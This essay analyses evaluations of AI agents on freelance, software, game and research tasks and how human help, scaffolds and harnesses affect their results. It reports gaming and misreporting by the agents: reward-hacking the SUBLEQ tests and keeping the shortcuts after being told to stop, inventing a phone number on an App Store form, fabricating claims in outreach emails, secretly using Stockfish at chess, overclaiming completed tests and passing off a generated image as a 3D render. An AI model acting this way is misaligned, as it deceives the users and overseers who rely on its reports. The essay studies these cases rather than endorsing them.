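Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers a much wider range of work, with 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. It is a benchmark rather than an open-world evaluation, because it has many tasks, a sealed-off computer and a single headline number, but the work is real and the agents do it without human help. The median project had taken the freelancers 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files and hands in finished work.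 Three human evaluators compare this with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance jobs. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached roughly 16%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Import AI (2026) both report 16.1%, while Scale Labs lists 15.8%, with Claude Opus 4.8 second at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 third at 6.3%. Anthropic has released newer models since, so the best available agent may well do better.

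Some of the rise comes from a more generous test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the testers tried to avoid underestimating the models because of a weak set-up. They ran each model in the best scaffold its own developer sells, on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. They raised the computing budget per project from $30 in the original test to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. Without running the old models in the new set-up, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better conditions. Even with these extensive efforts to avoid under-elicitation, about five projects in six still failed.

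Some of those projects might have passed if the client had looked at a draft and replied. The only published breakdown of failures comes from the index's early days, when almost every project failed. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing or unfinished parts, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape from one view to the next. A project could fail in more than one way. Any client would notice a video that stops halfway or a file that won't open, and a short message might have been enough to get it fixed. Clients would also notice childish drawing, but pointing it out wouldn't give the agent the skill to draw better.

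The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate on these projects stayed level or rose slightly as the time a human needed went up, whereas in the fifty-step example longer tasks go wrong more often. This suggests that catching slips would rescue only some of the failures. The agents still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time video game, yet they finish in minutes certain coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. Failure here seems to depend more on the type of work than on its length, as we would expect if the agents lacked particular skills. If they do, a helper could make up for a missing skill only by having it and using it.

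### Would a user have caught it?

The failures in these trials fall roughly into three groups: those any user could easily have fixed, those only an expert could have fixed, and those nobody noticed at the time. Nobody has counted how many failures belong in each group, and published accounts probably favour the funny ones, so the examples show what kinds of failure occur but not how common each kind is.

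Gemini's misclicks, the imaginary contact list and the made-up payment account all belong in the first group. So does a thank-you email that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote to a donor during the first Village fundraiser. It had invented the address, and a human had to explain that debugging wouldn't get the email delivered. A user can correct mistakes like these in one sentence, with no special knowledge. The unfairness objection is right about these cases, at least when the correction lasts, which it didn't with Claudius's discounts. Newer models also seem to have mostly stopped making these mistakes.

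Repairs that need an expert vary more in how much work they take. In the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead when another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. The correction was brief and the agents cancelled the deal, but few shopkeepers would have known to make it. Ho's economic website worked and looked good, but its forecasts of economic growth were far too low, and a visitor who didn't know the original would have had no reason to doubt them. Correcting them would have meant reworking a simulation with more than forty parameters and unstable numerical methods. Ho reckoned that rebuilding the site properly would take a person familiar with the model several days. He could see everything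 that was wrong with his article and still found it quicker to start over.

An attentive user may not help with the last group, because the work looks fine. During two of the Village's goals, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote their projects. Most contained fabrications, such as partnerships with charities that didn't exist or claims about who had adopted the agents' game. The organisers discovered this only after dozens had reached real people. In the chess tournament, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that had let Stockfish, a powerful chess program, choose their moves. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests on a list when it had done a fraction of them.

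These failures make an agent look better than it is, so any unfairness favors the agent. For one of the freelance projects, GPT-5.5 was supposed to produce a picture of a redesigned bathroom from its 3D model of the room. It delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator instead, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. Someone had to open the 3D file to find this out, so a hurried client who looked only at the picture could miss it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, and the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans had passed 6.25%. The Center attributes the difference to the judge's weakness at operating the professional software needed to inspect the files properly.

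## How much does human help change the result?

We can know that a user could have caught a mistake without knowing how much that would have improved the result. Evaluators rarely run the same long task with and without a helper, so most of the evidence comes from examining what people contributed to single runs. Some of this help comes while the agent is working, but much of it comes before the agent starts or after it finishes.

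### Five interventions on the way to the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues kept a fairly careful record of the help their agent got with its iPhone app. They asked for a simple app because they mainly wanted to see whether the agent could get through Apple's submission process. Besides writing the app, it had to publish a privacy policy on the web, prepare screenshots, fill in compliance forms and answer any objections from Apple's reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac and email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. It could ask the team for help, and somebody checked once a day whether it was stuck.

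The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes. Apple took 10 days to approve it. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 was spent on building and submitting the app. Almost all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied, which the agent did every five minutes because the team had shortened OpenClaw's usual 30-minute interval. Partway through, without anyone suggesting it, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

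People stepped in five times:

| What people did | Why the agent needed it | What the team blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Dealt with security prompts such as two-factor login | Apple blocks simulated clicks on them | Apple's rules |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | The agent couldn't complete the login itself | Apple's rules |
| Approved the app's release | Apple's policy requires a person's approval | Apple's rules |
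| Restarted OpenClaw | It had crashed | Infrastructure |
| Suggested reusing credentials it already had | The agent couldn't find them | The agent |

The app would not have appeared in the store without a person to approve the release, however well the agent handled the forms. A ban on all human help would therefore have turned this success into a failure that was no evidence about the agent's ability. The unfairness objection is right about a case like this one, though the definition of open-world evaluations already allows such help.

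The lost credentials are a less clear case. The agent asked for help while monitoring Apple's review, and a team member suggested reusing the credentials and dealing with the two-factor prompt. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the agent searched its memory briefly but never tried to sign in. Instead it found that a key to Apple's software interface was still stored where it should have been, and used that to resume monitoring. Since the agent didn't follow the rest of the advice, the useful part seems to have been the nudge to look again, which an automatic message might have provided just as well.

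The team describes its treatment of the crash as a judgment call. OpenClaw depends on a daemon, a program that runs in the background, and when the daemon crashed, someone had to restart it. The crash had nothing to do with Claude's ability to deal with Apple, so it makes sense to call it an infrastructure problem. But OpenClaw is part of the agent, and the team left most of its settings alone so that the result would reflect what a typical user could expect. A typical user's copy can crash too. If the question is whether agents could flood the App Store with nobody watching, a crash that a person had to fix arguably counts against them, which would raise the number of avoidable interventions from one to two. Such a crash probably wouldn't delay a determined spammer for long, though, because a short script can restart a crashed program.

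### The invented phone number

Apple's review form also asked for a phone number. The agent had asked the team about credentials, but this time it submitted a plausible number it had made up, one reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app. The team checked on the agent daily but didn't notice the fake number until it later reviewed the logs.

The agent may have invented the phone number because of how the team counted help. The team had told it that it was taking part in an evaluation and that avoidable requests for human input would count against it, although it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They wanted to make the agent more willing to ask, because an agent that didn't know the rules might avoid asking even when it should, and so do worse than it could. But under these rules, asking about the phone number might have counted against the agent, while inventing one would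 not unless somebody noticed. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the framing may have encouraged the agent to minimize visible requests. They also say it is hard to be sure, and they would have to repeat the run without the instruction to find out.

If they are right, the trial was unfair in a way that the usual objection doesn't mention. Few people would mark down an assistant for asking which phone number to put on a form, and a motivated user would have wanted the question and could have answered it in seconds. Making up the number instead made the run look better, because the app was published with one fewer intervention than if the agent had asked. A team that reported only the outcome and the number of interventions would have rewarded the agent for making something up.

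The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its screenshot in the store has obvious formatting errors. Anyone who tried the app before release could have pointed these out, and the agent might well have fixed them. Apple's reviewers raised no objections either, so the run provides no evidence of how well the agent responds to criticism.

### Twenty-two messages from an expert

In the app trial, people mostly did things that Apple wouldn't let the agent do. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos helped with the substance of the work in an experiment from early 2026, which he describes in *Can You Train a Computer?* (published under the name dimitrisp).

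He wanted to make a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, behave like a computer that runs programs in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The instruction takes three numbers, a, b and c. It subtracts the value at address a from the value at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it continues to the next instruction. Programmers can express any program this way, though very tediously. The transformer receives the whole state of the machine and has to produce the state after one instruction. It runs a program by repeatedly taking its own output as input.

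Papailiopoulos's group had already built such a transformer by hand-picking its weights, the numbers that determine what a network does. He didn't know whether training could find suitable weights. One of his students had tried, but the group gave up after at most a couple of weeks.

He gave the same prompt to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They could train the network or set its weights by hand, but they were not allowed to program the SUBLEQ logic directly into its calculations. To succeed, they had to reach 99% accuracy on each of four groups of tests.

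Kapoor and colleagues list this first round as fully autonomous and say that both agents failed by reward hacking, passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. Papailiopoulos gives a more complicated account, in which both agents tried training first and got nowhere. Codex then passed the tests by surrounding its transformer with ordinary program code that fetched the right values, rounded the results and worked out when to jump. Claude Code tried to set the weights by hand, but replaced part of the network with plain arithmetic. When Papailiopoulos asked whether one unusual component belonged in a real transformer, Claude Code answered that it didn't, rebuilt the network properly and passed every test. Its design needed four layers, compared with nine for his group's.

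So the supposedly unaided round included an intervention, and one of the agents finished with a legitimate result, although it had built the computer by hand instead of training it. This is close to an ideal case for the objection, since the agent replaced a cheat with work that an expert admired after being asked a single short question. But asking that question took expertise, and a user who only looked at test results would have accepted Codex's version because it passed.

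In the second round, Papailiopoulos began steering Codex, because he cared less about autonomy than about whether anyone could train such a computer at all. He sent about 26 messages over two sessions, most of them the sort a manager might send, such as telling it to use a faster processor, try a bigger model, train for longer and not quit until it had solved the problem. Codex worked for about 36 hours and produced 27 versions, but none reached 99%, and it kept its shortcuts even after he explicitly told it to stop cheating.

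Claude Code got 22 messages of a different kind. Papailiopoulos twice caught it moving part of the job outside the transformer and made it stop. He also asked why the network had to choose between some 65,000 symbols, one for each possible value, and suggested splitting the numbers into bytes, which cut the symbols to 256. He calls this change arguably the most important reason the training worked. Claude Code did all the engineering and had some useful ideas of its own about the order of training. The resulting network got every instruction right on about 3,700 new test cases and passed more than 99.5% of about 800 tests of programs it had never seen. It completed one 61-step calculation without an error.

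Papailiopoulos says he would reject the comparison between the two agents if he were reviewing it as research. He had also asked Claude Code to match the size of the Manchester Baby, a 1948 computer, which meant a small memory and values between −128 and 127. Codex was working with values up to about 8 million, and the errors that ruined its longer runs can't occur with numbers as small as Claude Code's. So part of the human's contribution was picking an easier version of the problem. Papailiopoulos suspects Codex would have succeeded with the same guidance, but he didn't try it.

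Still, the two agents got similar numbers of messages, so counting interventions would hide the difference he thinks mattered most. Anyone can tell an agent to try harder, and Codex got a lot of that sort of help without finishing the job. The suggestion about bytes came from somebody who had worked on the problem for years, and it corrected the plan, not just a mistake in carrying it out. The agents in the research experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues seem to have lacked that kind of help. If unaided trials underrate a model because nobody is there to make such suggestions, they do so mainly for users who are already experts in the task.

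### Help that doesn't look like help

The five interventions in the app trial don't include the preparation. The team spent about eight hours and $50 getting OpenClaw, the virtual Mac, the logging and the accounts to work, more than ten times as long as the agent took to build and submit the app. It also did two dry runs and fixed the faults it found. This is legitimate test setup, and a spammer would only have to do it once for thousands of apps. But a reader who hears that an agent published an app after "one avoidable intervention" may not realise that this depended on a skilled team's preparation.

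The preparation was more substantial in the compiler project that cost Anthropic about $20,000. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, working "without active human intervention". Carlini ran the agents in a loop that started a new session whenever one ended, but he gave them little detail about how to design the compiler. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

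He put most of his own effort into the tests and feedback that let the agents work without him. He collected good test suites, cut down the output so it wouldn't fill the agents' memory, and added a fast mode because an agent left alone would run tests for hours. He also watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he built automatic checks to prevent this.

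Carlini's most important contribution may have come when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test. But the kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini wrote a program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, a compiler known to work, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault lay in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down further. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files.

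The new tests Carlini added during the project were interventions in the ordinary sense of the word, because they changed what the agents could do next, even though he didn't have to tell the agents what was wrong with their code. The survey by Kapoor and colleagues lists his role as "Monitoring", which understates it. The title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) at least qualifies the claim, but it doesn't show how much intervention "Almost" covers.

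The result depended on the model as well as the tests. Carlini had tried earlier models on the same project. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first that could produce a compiler able to pass large test suites, but that compiler still couldn't compile any large real project. Expert help didn't remove all of Opus 4.6's limits. Carlini says he tried hard to fix several remaining faults and didn't fully succeed. The compiler still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produces also run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

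In the same month, the internet company Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, in under a week for about $1,100 in model costs. Its version, vinext, covers 94% of the functions that Next.js offers programmers. Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* quotes Cloudflare's chief technology officer as saying that no human hands had been on the keyboard. That may be nearly true of the code, since a model wrote almost every line. But Steve Faulkner, the engineer in charge, gives a much fuller account of his own part in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*.

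Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, then gave it one task at a time. He accepted work that passed the tests and sent back the errors when it failed. Some results were wrong, and he regularly had to correct course. He says that architecture, priorities and recognising dead ends were "all me". Kapoor and colleagues classify the project as collaborative, which seems right.

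Other people had also done much of the work years earlier. Next.js came with thousands of tests, and Faulkner's team copied many of them into the new project. An existing tool called Vite handled the hardest parts of turning source code into a website. Next.js was also so well documented that Claude had already learned how the framework should behave. Faulkner thinks the project wouldn't have gone nearly as well if any one of these had been missing. The $1,100 doesn't include the cost of creating them. The 94% coverage and passing test suite also don't guarantee a finished product, since Kapoor and colleagues note that later analyses found persistent security limitations.

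Tests that a person writes for an agent can make its run look more autonomous than it was. If a person tells an agent a hundred times that its latest change has broken something, an evaluator would record a hundred interventions. If the person instead writes a test beforehand that produces the same message each time, the evaluator records none, although the agent receives the same information. In terms of S(model, scaffold, budget, help), the person's effort has moved from help to the scaffold.

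This makes it misleading to compare unaided trials in different fields. Carlini could check his agents' compiler against GCC, and Faulkner could check vinext against Next.js, because the agents were remaking existing software. Claudius was running a shop, and although a rule about looking up costs first helped a good deal, no program could have checked within seconds whether a price for tungsten cubes was right for that office in that month. When agents do well alone on software and badly alone in business, some of the gap may come from the models' skills, but some comes from the constant automatic feedback that software agents get.

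### Repairs at the end

Even when an agent finishes without help, somebody may still have to make its work usable. In the METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 problems from two mature open-source software projects, but none of its work was ready to use. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to solve the problems. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts and estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to bring each one up to standard. For the four that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, or about a third of the original working time.

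None of these four attempts had adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One passed without doing its main job correctly. METR points out that many of these faults might be easy to fix individually, for example by telling the agent that it had forgotten the documentation. But every attempt had at least three kinds of fault, so the work of fixing them would add up.

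A passing attempt was useful to a user, but less than you'd expect from the test results. If the estimates are right, starting from the agent's work would have saved about two-thirds of the time on the problems where it passed the tests, and a little under half across all 15. The real saving would be smaller, because these figures leave out the time needed to read the agent's code and find the faults. The estimates are also rough, since the people who made them hadn't written the original solutions. METR used a basic scaffold, spent only a few hours improving the instructions, and doesn't regard the result as the best the model could do.

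In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 proposed changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to decide whether an agent has solved a real software problem. The maintainers decided whether to accept each change into their project or ask for revisions, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

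The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the highest score anyone could expect, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that had passed the automatic tests. The models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower with human reviewers than with the tests.

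METR doesn't call this a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to criticism, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after hearing from the maintainers. OpenAI similarly points out that benchmarks of this kind use problems that people originally solved together, often after long discussions. The human changes in METR's comparison had been through that process. METR thinks better prompts and more elicitation could probably fix many of the problems with code quality.

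How strongly this supports the unfairness objection depends on how much was wrong with the rejected changes. Some broke other parts of the project or didn't solve the problem, which is more serious than untidy code. The maintainers also estimated how far each change had progressed toward being acceptable. When METR counted anything above 80% as a pass, more of the models' changes passed, but so did more of the human ones. Relative to the human changes, the models again scored only about half as well as they had on the automatic tests. If most of the rejected work had needed only minor fixes, the models should have caught up at this lower standard.

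However, a change that is far from finished may still need only a little human help if the agent can do the rest once someone explains the problem. METR could test the objection quite directly by giving the agents the comments that the maintainers had already written on what was wrong, then asking the maintainers to review the second versions. Ho's forty comments weren't enough to rescue his article, but an agent revising code can at least rerun the tests to see whether it has broken anything, a check that Ho's agent didn't have for its prose.

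## Can better tools and prompts stand in for the missing human?

When an agent fails alone, people often complain both that nobody was there to help it and that its scaffold was poor. If the agent needed a person, a fair tester has to let somebody step in, but a tester can improve a poor scaffold before the run and still give no help during it. For example, the rule that made Anthropic's shopkeeping agent check prices before promising anything replaced some of the supervision an attentive owner would provide.

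If tools and prompts could do everything the missing person would have done, that person's absence wouldn't matter much, and the complaint about unfairness would really be about careless engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* uses the term "scaffold overhang" for cases where a broken tool, a missing instruction or the lack of a way to check the work hides an ability the model has.

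A single line in a prompt can make an agent fail. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents built on nine models, the newest from 2025, through 21,730 attempts at benchmark tasks. One benchmark's prompt included an instruction not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even when they had found the right information. Letting a model reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most of the comparisons.

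### Thirty-seven points from a change of software

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Nobody helps the agent during play, so the games are a good test of what software can do without a human helper.

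In July 2026, OpenAI also complained that this test was unfair. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

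OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger gap when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Its results, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, cover the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and a Provider Adapter harness with OpenAI's two settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
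|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The better software made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra with reasoning set to none in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

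A motivated user wouldn't have had to do anything to close this gap, because ChatGPT and Codex already use both settings. The lower score is therefore misleading as evidence of what people can achieve with OpenAI's products. ARC Prize uses it to compare models from different companies through the same plain interface. It also believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, which include deciding for itself what to write down. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

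A scaffold can also give a model too much help. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking, so the adapter probably makes the comparison fairer. But a third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write programs, which those people couldn't do. For one maze game, Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to predict where the guards would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the work of the model and its tools together.

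Comparing scores from different harnesses is also unfair. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gave the 99.9% and described it as the most the test could measure. News reports, including one by TNW, then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, so it was still much better than Sol, but by less than the headlines suggested.

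### Who was playing Pokémon?

A similar dispute broke out in the spring of 2025, when Google promoted Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet at Pokémon. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025), Gemini had got nearly twice as far in about a third as many actions (roughly 68,000 to Claude's 215,000). The essay argues that the lead doesn't show which model plays better, because the two had different scaffolds.

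Both scaffolds gave the model advice, labelled screenshots, data from the game's memory, a place for notes and a second copy of itself as a critic. Gemini also got a text map, a real advantage because neither model could read the game's screens well. To get around, Claude had a tool that walked it to any valid spot on the screen, while Gemini could ask another copy of itself to find a path. The essay describes Claude's tool as arguably the better one, but a commenter replied that Gemini's could plan a route halfway across a map, which spared Gemini the hardest part of the problem.

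Joel Z, the independent software engineer who ran the Gemini stream, was still changing the scaffold during the game. He denied that this was cheating, saying that he gave no walkthroughs, only general improvements, and that the developer of Claude's scaffold had made similar refinements before going live. His changes count as interventions only because he made them during the game.

Gemini was so confused by one maze in the game that Joel Z told it to stay on that floor and solve the maze. It refused and left the floor, but it got through after he gave it the pathfinding helper. The tool worked where a direct instruction hadn't, though this rare comparison covers only one maze and one model. Joel Z attributed Gemini's lead to its better framework and asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark.

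A tool doesn't help if the model ignores it. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, describes switching on a navigation tool that Claude rarely used. And if a scaffold contributes too much, the result no longer measures the model. David Hershey, who ran the Claude stream at Anthropic, said he had deliberately avoided over-engineering his scaffold. A small neural network trained on the game had already beaten Pokémon Red, so someone could in principle build a scaffold that did all the playing.

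*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) tested different combinations of model and scaffold on the opening of Pokémon Emerald to separate the effects of the two. Models without a scaffold completed effectively none of it. Models in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the general scaffolds that AI companies sell mainly for programming, lost track of where they were in the game. The same models succeeded in a scaffold built for Pokémon, which had a route-finding program and helper agents for battles and puzzles. Even in that scaffold, speed varied a lot between models. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 2 hours 24 minutes to beat the first gym leader, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 and 21 hours. An average human player needed about 1 hour 22 minutes.

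Newer models seem to need less of this support. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a scaffold that gave it only images. But newer models are still slow. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was the fastest of four models to earn the first badge in Pokémon Blue, but it took about four times as long as the human record. Kimi K3 never earned the badge.

In both sets of games, somebody could work out in advance what the model lacked, such as a map, a memory or a way around walls, and supply it. This is much harder for a task whose solution nobody knows yet.

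### Shadow evaluations

Scientific research is such a task, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave their agents a generous general-purpose scaffold for it. In their method, called a shadow evaluation, they take the central question of a good but unpublished paper, have an agent try to answer it, and ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

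The method avoids some weaknesses of anonymous peer review. NeurIPS, a major AI conference, twice had two separate committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

The team used questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become materially less accurate on new data. The papers' authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

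For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in the OpenClaw scaffold with $3,000 of model credits, separate credits for running experiments, a virtual computer and web access. It could check its remaining time and money, and delegate work to subagents. It could also get criticism at any time from a subagent given only the finished paper and a conference review form, and from three outside AI reviewing services.

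People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that affected Anthropic's reasoning models. They extended the original five-day deadline by 24 hours, because both agents had submitted papers that fell short by their own assessment and the team wanted to see the best the agents could do. They also asked for a rewrite because the papers were hard to read. The bug fix removed an incidental obstacle, and the extension gave the agents more time. The rewrite request was closer to help with the substance, but it doesn't seem to have solved the problem, since both graders complained about the prose.

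The personality paper got 2 out of 6, a reject, from David Africa, who called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The alarm paper got 1, a strong reject, from Viet Nguyen, who objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents did far better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed rented machines that kept crashing, and overcame every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw bug. The team had surveyed twelve of its collaborators before the runs, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

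From the logs, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues identify five ways in which the research itself went wrong:

- The agents had poor judgment about what publishable research requires. They ruled out promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data.
- They didn't respond creatively to criticism. When reviews attacked the design of the research, they added caveats and narrowed their claims.
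- They didn't go back and start again. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent more than 100 hours on a paper arguing that the task was impossible.
- They managed time and money badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
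- They lost track of instructions. Both papers were over the page limit, and only one agent used the paid review that each had been told to get.

Some of these look fixable with a scaffold. A program could refuse to let the agent stop early. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models against a time limit, a person did this by hand; according to the leaderboard, somebody prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up. That counts as an intervention under the definitions used here, but it requires no knowledge of the task, and a few lines of code could do the same. It is less clear whether more persistence would have helped these research agents. In its extra 24 hours, the personality agent chose to run a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed decisively, and the alarm agent's own reviewer still recommended a weak reject.

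### Feedback without a person

The scaffold included substitutes for several things a supervisor does, and some worked better than others. Fact-checking worked well. The team found five cases in which subagents made up or misreported results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught the error each time before it reached the final draft.

Using a subagent to supervise the plan worked badly. After the pilot runs, the team barred the agent from starting to write before 48 hours of exploration, but let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop was too lenient in much the same way. A fixed rule might have kept the agent exploring for longer, though not necessarily in a better direction.

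The agents also failed despite ample criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their internal reviewer never accepted a paper, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later named, including the hand-picked data. But it listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. When the outside services disagreed, both agents trusted the most lenient one too much. They could also have started over by giving the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did, much as Claude didn't use its navigation tool.

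A human supervisor might have made almost the same criticisms as the AI reviewers but helped more, by picking out the one that mattered and insisting on it. This is a guess, and Ho's forty comments show that an agent can receive a human expert's criticism and still produce a bad article.

The team also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5 running in Claude Code, to change the scaffold to prevent the failures seen in the pilot runs. Fable 5 had the results and logs of those runs, along with OpenClaw's documentation. Like the research agents, it drew broad conclusions from too little data. It put too much weight on a single example and swapped rules throughout the scaffold, but none of the changes seemed to address the main problems. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have weakened this attempt.

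### Could the scaffold still be to blame?

There is a reasonable case that the models could have done more with better tools and prompts. Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators said that the scaffold's limits might explain a failed run. This was a prediction, since they answered before seeing any results, but they knew the set-up in detail and many of them evaluate AI for a living.

The OpenClaw bug is a more specific worry. It crashed the agent's session 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the personality run. Each time, the team started a new session and pointed the agent to its files with a short summary of the error, but the agent lost context it had built up. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much losing earlier reasoning can hurt a model's performance, although there the loss happened after every move. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues answer that the two runs had similar failures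 and produced papers of similar quality, despite very different numbers of resets. The run with more resets did get the lower score, but one run on each of two different questions is very little evidence either way.

The team's better answer is its second experiment, in which they gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same time and money budgets. If the agent stopped early, a loop had another copy of the model review the paper and then set the agent back to work. The team reports that this run repeated nearly all of the earlier failures. The experiments were again too small, the paper made no new contribution, and its figures were badly formatted. The agent did find and use a real dataset of the kind the question called for, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

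It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Most of that went on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. A loop that prevents an agent from stopping early can't help once the money has gone. The team could add a daily spending limit, and a supervisor could have told the agent to slow down, but neither alone would have made its experiments more convincing.

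The Codex run makes it unlikely that OpenClaw's faults explain the result, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that general-purpose scaffolds share. In the Pokémon experiments by Karten and colleagues, three such scaffolds, including Codex, failed where a specialised one succeeded with the same models. A scaffold designed for research might also do better than either of the two that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried. They spent less effort refining the Codex version than the original OpenClaw version. But the people who built the Pokémon scaffold knew the route through the game. Nobody could have put equivalent knowledge into a scaffold for these two questions without first doing much of the research.

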